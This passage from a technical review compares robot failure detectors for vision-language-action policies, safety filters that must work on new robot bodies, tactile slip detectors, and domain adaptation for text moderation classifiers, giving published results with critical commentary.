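| Control policy | SAFE-MLP, seen | SAFE-MLP, unseen | FailureSpot-MLP, seen | FailureSpot-MLP, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 78.4 | 67.7 | 86.2 | 81.8 |
| π0-FAST | 68.3 | 69.5 | 90.8 | 82.6 |
| OpenVLA | 60.4 | 54.5 | 50.6 | 50.3 |

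SAFE-MLP averaged 64% on the unseen tasks here, compared with 76% for the same three control policies in the original LIBERO tests. Fewer training tasks are a likely cause of the lower average, although each team recorded its own attempts and may have processed them differently.

FailureSpot-MLP was clearly better than guessing for two control policies, but no better for OpenVLA. When judging individual moments in π0's unseen tasks, it scored 90.5%, compared with 76.6% for SAFE-MLP. On OpenVLA's unseen tasks, SAFE-LSTM scored slightly higher than both FailureSpot detectors.

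To test how much the rough labels helped, Ma and colleagues replaced them with labels for whole attempts and kept the second step. For π0, this barely changed the score on seen tasks but lowered it from 81.8% to 73.0% on unseen ones. The detector therefore seems to have learned something from the rough labels that carried over to new tasks. But the rough labels made almost no difference on π0-FAST's unseen tasks, and for OpenVLA the detector did better without them.

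The three control policies fail in different ways, which may explain these results. π0 often repeats the same unsuccessful grasp, π0-FAST tends to swing its arm about, and OpenVLA frequently freezes. Inconsistent or large movements are a good sign of failure for π0-FAST but a poor one for a frozen robot. When Ma and colleagues trained a detector on the rough labels alone, its AUROC on π0's unseen tasks was 30%, so it usually gave successes higher failure scores than actual failures.

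To deal with the early part of a failed attempt without extra labelling, Liu and colleagues use a target that rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. They report that it also improved the SAFE detectors. Huang and colleagues tried a similar target for their own detector and found no consistent benefit.

### Detection without recorded failures

Unlike SAFE and FailureSpot, *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need recorded failures. Its detector raises an alarm if either of two scores crosses its threshold.

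One score is a Mahalanobis distance between the control policy's current hidden features and those from its fine-tuning data. Seligmann and colleagues compute this distance for each future movement the model plans and take the largest. Many VLA models generate movements from random noise, which would make the features vary randomly, so the method uses the same noise sample every time.

The other score measures how much the robot's plan changes. A VLA model typically plans more movements than the robot carries out before the next plan arrives, so consecutive plans overlap. The detector compares the two plans' positions for the same moments, divides the gap by the arm's speed, and smooths the result so a single change of plan does not trigger an alarm.

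Seligmann and colleagues tested the method on two VLA models, X-VLA and π0.5, with six real-world tasks and about 80 attempts per task and model. They also used LIBERO-Plus, which adds disturbances to the LIBERO tasks. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and the score from guessing equals the share of attempts that fail. These scores are not comparable with AUROC.

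| | Plan consistency | Feature distance | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA, LIBERO-Plus | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Both models, average of real tasks | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The unfamiliarity score did worse than plan consistency in every row. Plan consistency alone was also slightly more accurate on average than the two combined, although Seligmann and colleagues argue that only the combination is reliable across tasks. The main reason to combine them is speed. On a measure of both precision and delay, where lower is better, the combination scored 0.18 for X-VLA on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 0.27 for plan consistency alone. For π0.5 the two were almost equal.

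These tests changed the conditions but did not include a separate set of unseen tasks. In a completely new task, the features could be far from the fine-tuning data even when the robot was succeeding, so the distance score would cause false alarms. Seligmann and colleagues also warn that the detector can miss a robot that is not following its instruction, since its features and plans may both look normal. They use conformal prediction to set a fixed threshold for each score but do not claim a formal safety guarantee.

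### Reading the actions alone

A detector that uses hidden features depends on the control policy it learned from, because another model's vectors may differ in meaning or length. In *SAFE*'s SimplerEnv tests, the two robots used separately trained versions of the same model, and the researchers had to train a separate detector for each.

ActProbe avoids this problem by using only the movements that the control policy outputs. It computes two numbers each time a new plan arrives. The first is the average squared difference between the overlapping parts of the new plan and the previous one. The second is the overall size of the planned movements, √(Σᵢ ‖aᵢ‖²), where aᵢ is the i-th movement in the plan. A small LSTM receives both numbers and the elapsed time. At the start, it also receives an encoding of the task instruction.

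Huang and colleagues compared ActProbe with SAFE using only the first quarter of each attempt, so the AUROC scores below are not comparable with those above. RoboCasa simulates household tasks.

| Control policy and simulator | SAFE-MLP, seen | SAFE-MLP, unseen | ActProbe, seen | ActProbe, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 77.3 | 58.9 | 80.1 | 71.4 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 80.9 | 67.9 | 76.3 | 73.8 |
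| GR00T, RoboCasa | 74.2 | 61.5 | 77.4 | 76.3 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 73.7 | 71.0 | 70.0 | 73.8 |
| Average | 76.5 | 64.8 | 76.0 | 73.8 |

SAFE-MLP and ActProbe scored almost the same on seen tasks, but on unseen tasks SAFE-MLP lost about 12 points and ActProbe lost only 2. In an earlier round of tests, Huang and colleagues also gave ActProbe the position and speed of the robot's hand, which made it worse on new tasks. Its score on OpenVLA's unseen tasks dropped from 73.0% to 62.6%, while its score on seen tasks fell by only 3 points.

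Ma and colleagues found a smaller advantage when they tested ActProbe with three seen tasks. Over whole attempts at unseen tasks, it scored 69.5% for π0 and 58.5% for OpenVLA, 2 and 4 points above SAFE-MLP. Huang and colleagues reported far higher whole-attempt scores of 87.9% and 99.1%. ActProbe had more training tasks in their tests, but failed attempts run to the time limit, so elapsed time may also have helped it. Their whole-attempt scores are therefore doubtful evidence that ActProbe recognises failures.

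Huang and colleagues tested transfer to a different control policy by training ActProbe on GR00T and applying it unchanged to π0.5 in the same simulator. A detector that reads GR00T's hidden features could not have been applied to π0.5 without some way of translating between the two models. ActProbe's early AUROC ranged from 58.1% to 70.2% across six task categories, which is better than guessing, but 58% is too low to be of much practical use.

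The detector was also tested on a real humanoid robot, with GR00T as the control policy and thresholds from simulation. Each of two picking tasks had 12 trials, and a detector was correct if it raised an alarm in a failed trial or raised none in a successful one.

| Task | ActProbe | SAFE-MLP | STAC-Single |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a pear | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Pick up a milk carton | 5 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

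One of two trivial rules, always raising an alarm or never raising one, must be correct in at least 6 of any 12 trials, and ActProbe did no better than that on either task. Huang and colleagues present this as successful transfer because ActProbe was correct more often than the other detectors. STAC-Single, another detector that compares overlapping plans, was wrong in all 12 pear trials. It probably gave the same answer every time, which would suggest that its threshold was badly set. Both the robot's body and the tasks had changed, so the test cannot show which change caused the errors.

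Using only actions has other drawbacks. The detector has no direct evidence that an object has slipped from the gripper until the control policy reacts. OpenVLA plans one movement at a time, so its plans do not overlap, and ActProbe compares consecutive movements instead. The size measure also depends on how many movements a plan contains. In Ma and colleagues' tests, π0 planned 50 movements at a time and π0-FAST planned 10, so plans with equally large movements would differ in overall size by a factor of about 2.2.

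ActProbe also relies on the instruction, which can lead to errors on a new task. On coffee-making tasks, its early AUROC was 82.3% with the correct instruction, 62.8% in a version without an instruction, and 40.0% with an instruction from an unrelated category.

### Reading camera images

ReAP uses camera images, so it can respond to a dropped object even if the robot carries on as planned. A general-purpose vision network called DINOv2 converts each image into a representation, and a smaller network trained on successful and failed attempts turns that representation into a risk score. A predictor uses the control policy's proposed movements to estimate what the representation will be after the robot carries them out. The final layer that produces the risk score also scores this predicted representation, and the system raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold.

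Liu and colleagues' main measure rewards early alarms:

½ × (average share of a failed attempt still left at the alarm + share of successes without an alarm),

where a missed failure counts as zero. A detector that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, and so does one that always raises an alarm at once.

On LIBERO-10, ReAP scored 0.701 to SAFE-MLP's 0.622 with OpenVLA, and 0.780 to 0.758 with π0. In three real-world tasks with 40 test attempts each, ReAP scored higher on stacking plates (0.818 to 0.801) and picking up cubes (0.718 to 0.572) but slightly lower on folding cloth (0.603 to 0.624). With so few attempts, only the result for cubes suggests a substantial difference.

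Liu and colleagues trained a separate monitor for each control policy, so these scores do not measure transfer from one policy to another. The training and test attempts also came from the same sets of tasks. The researchers write that how well ReAP transfers may depend on how many tasks and kinds of failure its training data cover.

The image detector could in principle keep working after someone replaced the control policy, since it needs neither hidden features nor actions. It also takes only about 10 milliseconds and doesn't have to wait for the control policy, which needs 67 milliseconds to plan. But if the new policy froze where the old one had dropped things, the detector might have no examples of freezing. A new camera position or unfamiliar objects could also affect it more than they would affect a detector that uses only actions.

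The predictor makes the system depend on the control policy again. When Liu and colleagues trained it for OpenVLA without information about the proposed movements, its score fell from 0.683 to 0.520, close to that of a detector that never raises an alarm. When they replaced the movements with those from another attempt at the same task, the score fell to 0.618. A new control policy whose plans had a different length or format would therefore probably need a new predictor, even if the image detector could stay unchanged.

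## Robot safety filters on new bodies and sensors

A robot can take on a new task or control policy without any change to its body, but when a laboratory replaces one make of arm with another, the safety filter has to work on a new body. *SAFE* did not test its failure detector across different robot bodies.

### One hand movement, two arms

Imagine two robot arms, each with an upper arm and a forearm of equal length. The links are 35 cm long on the small robot and 45 cm on the large one. Both hands start 68 cm in front of the shoulder and move straight back by 8 cm, which forces the elbows outwards. If L is the length of each link and d the distance from shoulder to hand, the elbow lies

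√(L² − (d/2)²)

to the side of the straight line between them. The small robot's elbow moves from 8 cm to 18 cm away from that line, and the large robot's from 29 cm to 34 cm. If a box stands beside the elbow, 31 cm from the line, the small robot misses it and the large one hits it.

Many vision-language-action (VLA) models output only the movement of the hand and leave each robot's controller to work out the joint angles. A filter that receives only the hand's position and movement can get identical inputs from two robots with different arms, even when the correct labels differ. To tell these cases apart, the filter also needs the planned path of the rest of the arm.

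### How CrossSafe scores a movement

Tabbara and colleagues give their filter a separate token, a list of 256 numbers, for each moving link of the robot. The tokens come from HoloBrain-0, a pretrained robot model whose weights they keep frozen. It also produces tokens for patches of the camera images, each with a position in three dimensions. The filter then scores a proposed movement in four steps:

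1. It adds physical details to each link's token, including the link's orientation, its speed and its position relative to the base of the arm. It divides that position by the arm's reach, so that similar poses of a long and a short arm get similar values. The speeds are those of the links in a frame shared by all robots, because the same joint speed moves different arms differently.
2. Each link gathers information from the image patches. The weight of a patch depends on how well its features match the link's and on a learned function of its distance and direction. The network can therefore learn to concentrate on a nearby obstacle.
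3. The filter adds an estimate of how the proposed movement would shift each link, and repeats the second step from the new positions.
4. A small network gives each link a safety score Qᵢ, and the filter combines the scores into one value Q.

If Q is negative, the filter marks the movement as unsafe. A second network, trained together with the first, then supplies a replacement movement in joint angles, and the motion planner replans from the robot's resulting position. Because the same networks process every link, the filter can run on arms with different numbers of joints.

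The combined value is a soft minimum,

Q = −T log Σᵢ exp(−Qᵢ / T), with T = 0.4.

This formula makes Q depend slightly on the number of links. Four of the five robots in the study have 14 tokens, and the Franka-Panda has 16. If all links had the same score, the extra two would lower Q by 0.4 × log(16/14), or about 0.05. That makes the filter a little more cautious on the Franka, even though the threshold stays at zero.

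Q estimates the smallest safety margin that the robot will meet if it makes the proposed movement and then acts as well as it can. During training, the target for each step is

(1 − γ) h(s) + γ min{h(s), best Q at the next step},

where h(s) is the current distance to the obstacle and γ = 0.9. If γ were 1, the target would be the smaller of the present margin and the best future one. A lower γ makes training more stable but discounts distant dangers. The filter runs 25 times per simulated second, so a collision one second ahead has a weight of 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. Even a perfectly trained network would therefore rate some states as safe when a collision had become unavoidable. This matters less for an arm that can stop quickly, and Tabbara and colleagues do not measure how often it happens.

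### Leaving one of five bodies out

Tabbara and colleagues simulated five two-armed robots in RoboTwin 2.0 on five tasks, such as stacking bowls or putting bread in a basket. They placed a drinks carton in the path of the moving object and used a motion planner that did not account for the carton. For each of five models, they trained the filter on four robots and tested it on those four and the fifth, with 50 attempts at each task on each robot.

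The table gives the percentage of attempts with at least one contact with the carton and the percentage in which the robot completed the task. Each robot's averages come from the published results for individual tasks.

| Robot | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, robot in training | Collisions, robot unseen | Success, no filter | Success, robot in training | Success, robot unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
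| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4 | 13.3 | 44.4 | 24.0 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| ARX-X5 | 75.2 | 42.5 | 40.0 | 32.8 | 27.9 | 30.0 |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0 | 57.1 | 60.4 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 45.2 |
| Piper | 51.6 | 29.3 | 56.0 | 26.8 | 22.6 | 29.2 |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2 | 56.9 | 48.4 | 37.2 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| Average | 64.1 | 39.8 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 23.7 | 29.4 |

On average, the filter reduced collisions by 24 points on robots from its training set and by 14 points on an unseen robot, a difference of about 10 points. The standard deviation between the five models was 3.8 points for training robots and 8.3 for unseen ones. Results on unseen robots ranged from a 35-point reduction for the ARX-X5 to a 4-point increase for the Piper. If we treat the five robots as a random sample of two-armed robots, the 95% confidence interval for the average reduction on an unseen robot is about −5 to 33 points. The results are encouraging, but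 five robots are too few to establish that the filter will help on another one.

The filter did not make the Piper robot safer when the Piper was left out of its training set. The collision rate rose from 51.6% without the filter to 56.0% with it, though with 250 attempts that rise could be chance. Collisions rose in three tasks, fell in one and stayed the same in one. The filter had cut the collision rate to 29.3% when the Piper was in the training set.

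The Aloha-AgileX's collision rate overstates how well the filter worked. The rate fell to 13.3% when the robot was in the training set, but the robot then completed only 2.2% of its tasks, compared with 24% without the filter. A robot that gets stuck before it reaches the carton also avoids a collision. Excluding the Aloha, the average collision rate is 63.5% with no filter, 46.5% with the filter on training robots, and 51.2% with the filter on unseen ones. A completed task may also include a collision. The unfiltered Franka hit the carton in 32% of its attempts to stack two blocks and succeeded in 90%, so at least 22% of attempts included both a collision and a success.

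The unseen Franka is a demanding test because it has seven joints per arm, while all the training robots had six. The full CrossSafe filter lowered the Franka's collision rate by almost 6 percentage points, but three simpler versions raised it to between 66.4% and 79.2%. These versions lacked the extra link details, the distance-based attention, or both. But averaged over all five unseen robots, the version without either addition had a collision rate of 51.5%, less than 2 percentage points higher than the full filter's, and completed 35.0% of tasks, compared with 29.4% for the full filter. The additions may matter mainly when the new robot's body has a different structure from those in training.

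### One training body or four

Tabbara and colleagues also trained five filters, each on a single robot. The table gives averages in per cent, with the standard deviation across the five filters.

| | Trained on one robot | Trained on four robots |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions, training robots | 37.6 ± 21.3 | 39.8 ± 3.8 |
| Collisions, unseen robots | 54.4 ± 8.2 | 49.8 ± 8.3 |
| Success, training robots | 18.7 ± 10.2 | 23.7 ± 2.8 |
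| Success, unseen robots | 27.0 ± 5.5 | 29.4 ± 15.7 |

Training on four robots instead of one lowered collisions on unseen robots by 4.6 points, which is small next to the differences between filters. The gain came from the ARX-X5, the UR5 and the Franka. On the other two robots, the filters trained on a single other body had fewer collisions, with rates of 45.8% compared with 56.0% on the Piper and 34.8% compared with 44.4% on the Aloha. The filters for four robots also started with four times as many recorded attempts, because the researchers collected 20 for each combination of robot and task. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of more bodies from that of more initial data.

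Some of the poor results have little to do with moving the filter to a new robot. The filter trained only on the UR5 had a collision rate of 68.8% on that robot, worse than the 61.2% with no filter. The filter trained without the UR5 did much better, at 48.4%. Each figure for an unseen robot comes from a single training run, so an unlucky run could look like a failure to transfer.

### What the collision rate leaves unclear

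A filtered robot can hit the carton because the classifier missed the danger, because it flagged the danger too late, or because the replacement movement was itself unsafe. The collision rate includes all three kinds of failure, and Tabbara and colleagues report no AUROC, recall or false-positive rate for the classifier alone. The filter replaced 13.2% of movements on training robots and 9.2% on unseen ones. The lower replacement rate and higher collision rate on unseen robots suggest that the filter missed more dangers on them. If so, a different threshold might prevent some of the additional collisions, but testing that would require the scores and outcomes of individual movements.

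The evaluation also put the carton in the robot's way every time, so it doesn't show how often the filter would interrupt a robot with a clear path. The carton was the only obstacle in training and testing, so the test gives little evidence of how the filter would handle other shapes or moving people.

Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that HoloBrain-0's original training may have included the held-out robots, so these robots can be called "unseen" only for the parts of the filter that the researchers trained themselves. All the tests took place in simulation, which can pause while the computer works. One pass through the encoders and the filter took 73 milliseconds on the researchers' graphics card, but a real robot running at 25 steps a second would need an answer within 40 milliseconds.

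### Limits specific to each robot

Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, oppose sharing safety limits between robots. They accept that robots can share a model of what will happen in a scene, because a door swings the same way whichever robot opens it. But stopping distance, joint limits and the slope a robot can climb are specific to each robot. They argue that a network trained on pooled data would estimate these limits by interpolating between robots, and that errors in these limits are dangerous.

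The framework uses a shared network to predict the progress and collision risk of up to 16 candidate movements and rank them. A separate shield for each robot then applies eight fixed checks, including collisions, joint limits, speed and whether the robot can still brake in time. The shield has no learned parameters, and the ranking cannot override its checks. To add a robot, an engineer supplies its specifications and verifies its emergency stop again.

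Zhong and colleagues tested the framework in simulation on LIBERO's long tasks, with 600 attempts per version.

| | Task success | Collisions | Robot stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| With the shield | 55% | 4% | 17% |
| With the learned ranking | 59% | 9% | 10% |
| With both | 62% | 3% | 9% |

The shield accounts for most of the fall in collisions, and the ranking mainly helps the robot finish its task. The full framework's 3-point lead in task success over ranking alone could be due to chance. The researchers planned a test on several robots but have not run it, so they have no measurements to support their case against shared limits. Their false-negative rates for the learned collision predictor are also hard to accept. They set each threshold for 90% recall on validation data, so even random scores should miss only about 10% of collisions, but they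 report a false-negative rate of 88% for random scores.

Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *X-Safe*, go further and use no learned safety classifier at all. Tabbara and colleagues cite the method under an earlier title, Any-Body Guard. It calculates a new safe region at every step from the robot's own geometry:

1. It samples joint positions that the robot could reach in its next movement.
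2. A collision checker places a digital model of the robot in each position and tests whether it touches itself or a known object.
3. If too many positions collide, the method cuts away the part of the region around them and samples again, up to 12 times.
4. It shortens the proposed movement so that the robot stays inside the region. If it cannot find a region that passes the test, it steers the robot towards the middle of the best one it has.

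For a new arm, the user supplies a standard file that describes the links and joints. Nobody has to collect crashes or retrain anything.

In the simulator, a Franka arm picked a can out of a cluttered bin. Collision rates here are a share of all time steps, so they are not comparable with the CrossSafe figures. RAIL is an earlier filter with formal guarantees.

| | Task success | Time steps in collision |
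|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.3% | 31.3% |
| RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% |
| X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% |

The paper's text gives 0.02% for the last figure, but either way the collisions almost disappeared. X-Safe intervened in 54% of time steps, mostly by slowing the arm near obstacles. Steering away from danger also mattered. When Beaudin and colleagues made the robot stop instead, it got stuck near obstacles and task success fell to 44%.

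In tests on a real xArm7, with 25 attempts in each condition, the robot without a filter hit an added obstacle every time and completed 52% of its tasks. With X-Safe, it had no collisions and completed 44%, but successful attempts took an average of 97 seconds instead of 54. Having no collisions in 25 attempts is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 11%. The robot also had no collisions in 20 further attempts in which the filter used a camera's estimate of the obstacle's position.

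The method has a probabilistic guarantee: with high confidence, no more than a fraction ε of the safe region is actually in collision. The number of samples must be at least

2 log(1/δ) / (ετ²),

where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails and τ is a setting of the statistical test. For the published values (ε = 0.02, δ = 0.005 and τ = 0.5), this gives about 2,120 samples, but the list of settings gives 1,024. Unless the code draws more samples than that, δ is closer to 8% than to 0.5%. The guarantee also covers the region as a whole, while a control policy could repeatedly choose movements in its unsafe corner. The measured collision rates are more convincing than the formal guarantee.

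X-Safe transferred between two robot arms with nearly the same settings, and it worked on real hardware. It is the stronger choice when the position and shape of every nearby object are known. It cannot account for an obstacle missing from its digital model, and Beaudin and colleagues leave moving people and hazards such as spilt liquid to future work. CrossSafe uses camera images and needs no list of objects, although it too needs an accurate description of the robot. Nobody has compared the two on the same robots and tasks.

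The two approaches can also be combined, so that a shared model looks for hazards and a separate check for each robot makes the final decision. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a position paper from Grid Robotics, proposes a similar division. A general model would plan the work, while a layer built for the particular body would keep the robot stable and enforce its control limits without waiting for the general model.

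An experiment with a different kind of classifier illustrates why such a layer is useful. In *Embodiment-Classifier Guidance*, Han and Niranjani (2026) trained a small classifier to tell successful movements on an altered robot from successful ones on the original, and used it to steer a frozen π0 model. In simulation, average success rose from 72% to 80% when they changed the arm's controller, for instance by delaying its commands. With a locked wrist, success fell from 68.5% to 36%, because the classifier steered the model toward movements the wrist could no longer make. A fixed check of the joint limits could have rejected those movements.

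### Slip detectors on new hardware

A slip detector is a safety classifier that warns when an object is sliding out of a robot's hand. Many use tactile sensors that film the inside of a soft skin as it deforms.

Training a slip detector on a real robot wears out the sensor's skin, and sharp objects can damage it. *SimTac* (2025), which presents a simulator for camera-based touch sensors, therefore trained its detector on simulated images. The detector takes eight images in a row and can use the fact that a slipping object moves while the markers on the skin stay almost still. Its accuracy was 97.89% on simulated images and 92.06% on real ones, so its error rate nearly quadrupled, from 2.1% to 7.9%.

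A changed grip can cause a larger loss than that, even on the same hand. *Slip detection for grasp stabilisation with a multi-fingered tactile robot hand* (2020) describes two slip classifiers, called global and local, that were tested on a grasp absent from their training data. The global classifier scored 92.5%, a drop of 2.5 points. The local one scored 77.5%, down from the 90% on the familiar grasp that its published average implies. Testing only the familiar grasp would have shown a gap of 5 points between them instead of 15.

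Neither study moved a slip detector to another make of sensor or another robot. *SlipSense* (2026) did apply one trained model, without retraining, to other contact locations, robot platforms and numbers of fingers. It also found hardware effects that could mislead a detector after a move. A piezoelectric sensor can register a change of grip as slip, and another sensor in the study reacts to vibration left over from the gripper's own movement. A new gripper that shook for longer could therefore cause false alarms.

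Two sensors of the same model can differ too. *Sensor-Invariant Tactile Representation* (2025) describes four GelSight Mini sensors whose images vary in brightness and colour because of their coatings and small manufacturing differences. The researchers train a model on each sensor in turn and test it on the others. They test object recognition and position estimation, but the same procedure would show how much accuracy a slip detector loses when someone replaces a worn sensor.

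Moving a model between different sensor designs can go much worse. In *Transferable Tactile Transformers for Representation Learning Across Diverse Sensors and Tasks* (2024), a model trained on several tactile sensors was only slightly better than guessing at recognising objects through two new ones. Further training on 2,000 examples raised its accuracy to 17%. Yet before any further training, the same model estimated an object's position through one of the new sensors with an error close to the best achievable. A sensor change that badly degrades one classifier may hardly affect another, so a team would need to test its own slip detector on the new sensor.

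## Adapting text classifiers with unlabelled text

A platform's unlabelled posts show how its members write, including their slang, misspellings and usual message length. Self-supervised adaptation trains the classifier on these posts, using a training signal taken from the posts themselves. The main experiments on text moderation date from 2021 and 2022 and used networks much smaller than current language models.

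### Masked-word training

The simplest procedure has four steps:

1. Take BERT or a similar pretrained transformer.
2. Hide about 15% of the words or word fragments in the target posts and train the network to predict them from the surrounding text.
3. Add a classification layer and train the network on the labelled source posts.
4. Use the resulting classifier on the target posts.

Suppose people on the target platform use "banana" as a code word for an ethnic group. In step 2, the network sees the word where names of groups usually appear, so its representation of "banana" moves towards those names. In step 3, it learns from the source labels to classify contempt for such groups as hateful, and this can carry over to posts with the code word. But all the labels come from the source, so if the target platform has a different rule about friendly insults, the network won't learn it by predicting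 hidden words.

Step 3 can also undo part of step 2, because the network may lose what it learned about the target posts while it adjusts to the source posts. Karouzos, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2021), in *UDALM*, therefore continue the masked-word training during step 3. Their joint loss is

L = λ × (classification loss on source texts) + (1 − λ) × (masked-word loss on target texts),

where λ is the share of source texts in each batch. They used 4 source texts and 32 target texts at a time, so λ was 1/9. The classification loss preserves the network's ability to do the task. The masked-word loss preserves its knowledge of the target language, and it also discourages the network from fitting the peculiarities of the source texts too closely.

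Karouzos and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that labels Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They moved the classifier between reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, which gives 12 source-target pairs.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Source labels only | 89.9% |
| Masked-word training, then source labels | 90.8% |
| Joint loss (UDALM) | 91.7% |

UDALM removed about 18% of the errors that remained after training on source labels alone. However, this kind of move was easy because it involved no concept shift or label shift. The number of stars determined the label in every product category, and half of the labelled reviews in each category were positive.

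The joint loss also helps a team decide when to stop training, since without target labels they cannot measure whether further training is still useful. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped at the lowest classification loss on the source data, average accuracy was 91.3%. Stopping at the lowest joint loss gave 91.7%, the same as training for a fixed ten passes through the data.

Published gains from masked-word training can be too high if the unlabelled text includes the test posts. *BanglishDepYT* (2026) describes a classifier for signs of depression in Bengali comments, adapted on 163,217 unlabelled comments that included all 150 test comments. Adaptation used the text of the test comments but not their labels, and the paper warns that even this may favour the adapted model. A platform searching its own archive can legitimately adapt on the posts it will classify, but when the goal is to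 filter future posts, the test posts should be kept out of the adaptation data.

### Feature alignment

Feature alignment uses the unlabelled posts to change the network's internal features. Three parts train together. A feature extractor turns each text into a list of numbers, a classifier predicts the label from those numbers, and a domain network tries to tell from the same numbers whether the text came from the source or the target. The extractor learns features that help the classifier but defeat the domain network. It minimises

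classification loss − λ × (domain network's loss).

If the domain network does no better than chance at telling source text from target text, the classifier cannot rely on a feature that occurs only in the source. This also reduces the distance between source and target in the Ben-David bound.

The training is hard to keep stable. Karouzos and colleagues point out that the extractor can raise the domain network's loss by making it label every source text as target and every target text as source, but the features then still separate the two settings perfectly. Training also suffers when the domain network is always right, because its loss is then nearly flat and gives the extractor little indication of how to improve. Even after they tuned λ, alignment averaged 87.7% accuracy on Amazon reviews, about two points lower than using source labels alone.

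OpenAI's 2022 moderation system used a more stable version of alignment, because models trained on short public texts had done badly on its longer production traffic. OpenAI's testers also found that the model gave high hate scores to texts containing "#". Markov and colleagues think this happened because academic datasets that contain only short tweets include many hateful examples.

Their version replaces the domain network with a critic D, which gives each text's features a number of any size instead of a probability. The extractor and the classifier minimise, while the critic maximises,

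classification loss + λ × | average D on source texts − average D on target texts |,

with λ = 0.01. The gap between the two averages approximates the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of features would have to move to coincide with the other. It becomes smaller as the two sets approach each other, even while they remain easy to tell apart, so the extractor always has a direction in which to improve. The critic could widen the gap simply by multiplying its own weights, so the developers kept every weight between −0.01 and 0.01.

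Markov and colleagues tested alignment at three stages of the project. The first training set had about 90,000 labelled public texts. The second added 69,000 synthetic examples, and the third added 60,000 labelled texts from production traffic. Alignment also used 100,000 unlabelled production texts. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve on production traffic, averaged over three runs.

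| Category | Public | Public, aligned | With synthetic | With synthetic, aligned | With production labels | With production labels, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.730 | 0.726 | 0.745 | 0.943 | 0.939 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.759 | 0.779 | 0.777 | 0.911 | 0.936 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.491 | 0.551 | 0.476 | 0.843 | 0.818 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.643 | 0.570 | 0.577 | 0.851 | 0.854 |
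| Violence | 0.490 | 0.529 | 0.532 | 0.531 | 0.640 | 0.633 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.453 | 0.093 | 0.507 | 0.443 | 0.533 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.369 | 0.326 | 0.356 | 0.453 | 0.482 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.086 | 0.296 | 0.621 | 0.632 |
| Average | 0.385 | 0.532 | 0.458 | 0.533 | 0.713 | 0.728 |

With only public labels, alignment improved the score in every category and raised the average by 0.15. After the developers added synthetic examples, the entire average gain came from self-harm and graphic violence, while the score for hate fell from 0.551 to 0.476. With labelled production texts, the average gain was less than 0.02, and scores in three categories fell slightly. Markov and colleagues suspect that the network could not find features that worked very well for both public and production texts.

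Production labels improved performance far more than alignment did. Even the unaligned model scored 0.713 with them, while the best average without them was 0.533. Alignment was most useful at the start of the project, when OpenAI had few alternatives.

The figures for rare categories are uncertain. The validation set had about 5,500 production texts. If these were a random sample of traffic, the rates that Markov and colleagues found elsewhere suggest that only about five involved self-harm and two contained hateful threats. One or two texts could then have changed a score considerably.

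### When the share of abuse differs

Matching the features of source and target posts can cause errors if the two settings have different shares of abusive posts. Suppose 30% of source posts and 5% of target posts are abusive, and alignment gives the features the same distribution in both settings. A classifier that is perfect on the source flags 30% of source posts, so it also flags 30% of target posts, although only 5% of them are abusive.

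| Out of 1,000 posts | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 300 | 50 |
| Flagged | 300 | 300 |
| Harmless but flagged | 0 | at least 250 |

If 30% of source posts but only 5% of target posts are abusive, at least 26% of the harmless target posts end up among the abusive ones, and precision cannot exceed 17%. If the shares are reversed, the classifier would miss at least 250 of the 300 abusive posts in a target set of 1,000. The domain network cannot prevent these errors because it only compares the two sets as wholes and receives no labels for the target.

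How much damage this does depends on whether it changes the order of the posts' scores. If alignment raises the scores of all target posts without changing their order, the 50 abusive posts still have the highest scores, and a stricter threshold corrects the problem. But if alignment mixes harmless posts in with abusive ones, no threshold can separate them.

The precision-recall scores in OpenAI's experiment do not depend on a threshold, so they would not reveal the milder problem. OpenAI's alignment was also only partial. Only 3.4% of randomly sampled texts from its traffic violated any category, and the share of harmful texts in its public data was probably much higher. Alignment still helped on average.

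Sarwar and Murdock (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Hate Speech Detection Using a Data Augmentation Approach*, tested an alignment method called ACAN, which is also designed to keep target posts away from the boundary between the classes. They adapted it from a set of tweets, 42% of which were hateful, to posts from the Stormfront forum, 11% of which were hateful. ACAN caught 93% of the hateful posts, but its precision was only 13%, so it flagged roughly 80% of the harmless ones. The difference in the share of hateful posts can't fully explain this, because a classifier that flagged posts at the source rate would have flagged only about 42% of them. ACAN did rank posts better than a similar network without adaptation, with an AUROC of 65% compared with 51%, but it produced too many false alarms to be usable at its default threshold.

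### Both methods on abusive tweets

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Cross-corpora Abusive Language Detection* (Bose, Illina and Fohr, 2021) compared masked-word training with feature alignment on three Twitter datasets. In the Davidson dataset, 83% of tweets are abusive, mostly with explicit profanity. The Waseem dataset is 27% abusive, and much of that abuse is subtle sexism. HatEval is 42% abusive and covers hatred of women and immigrants.

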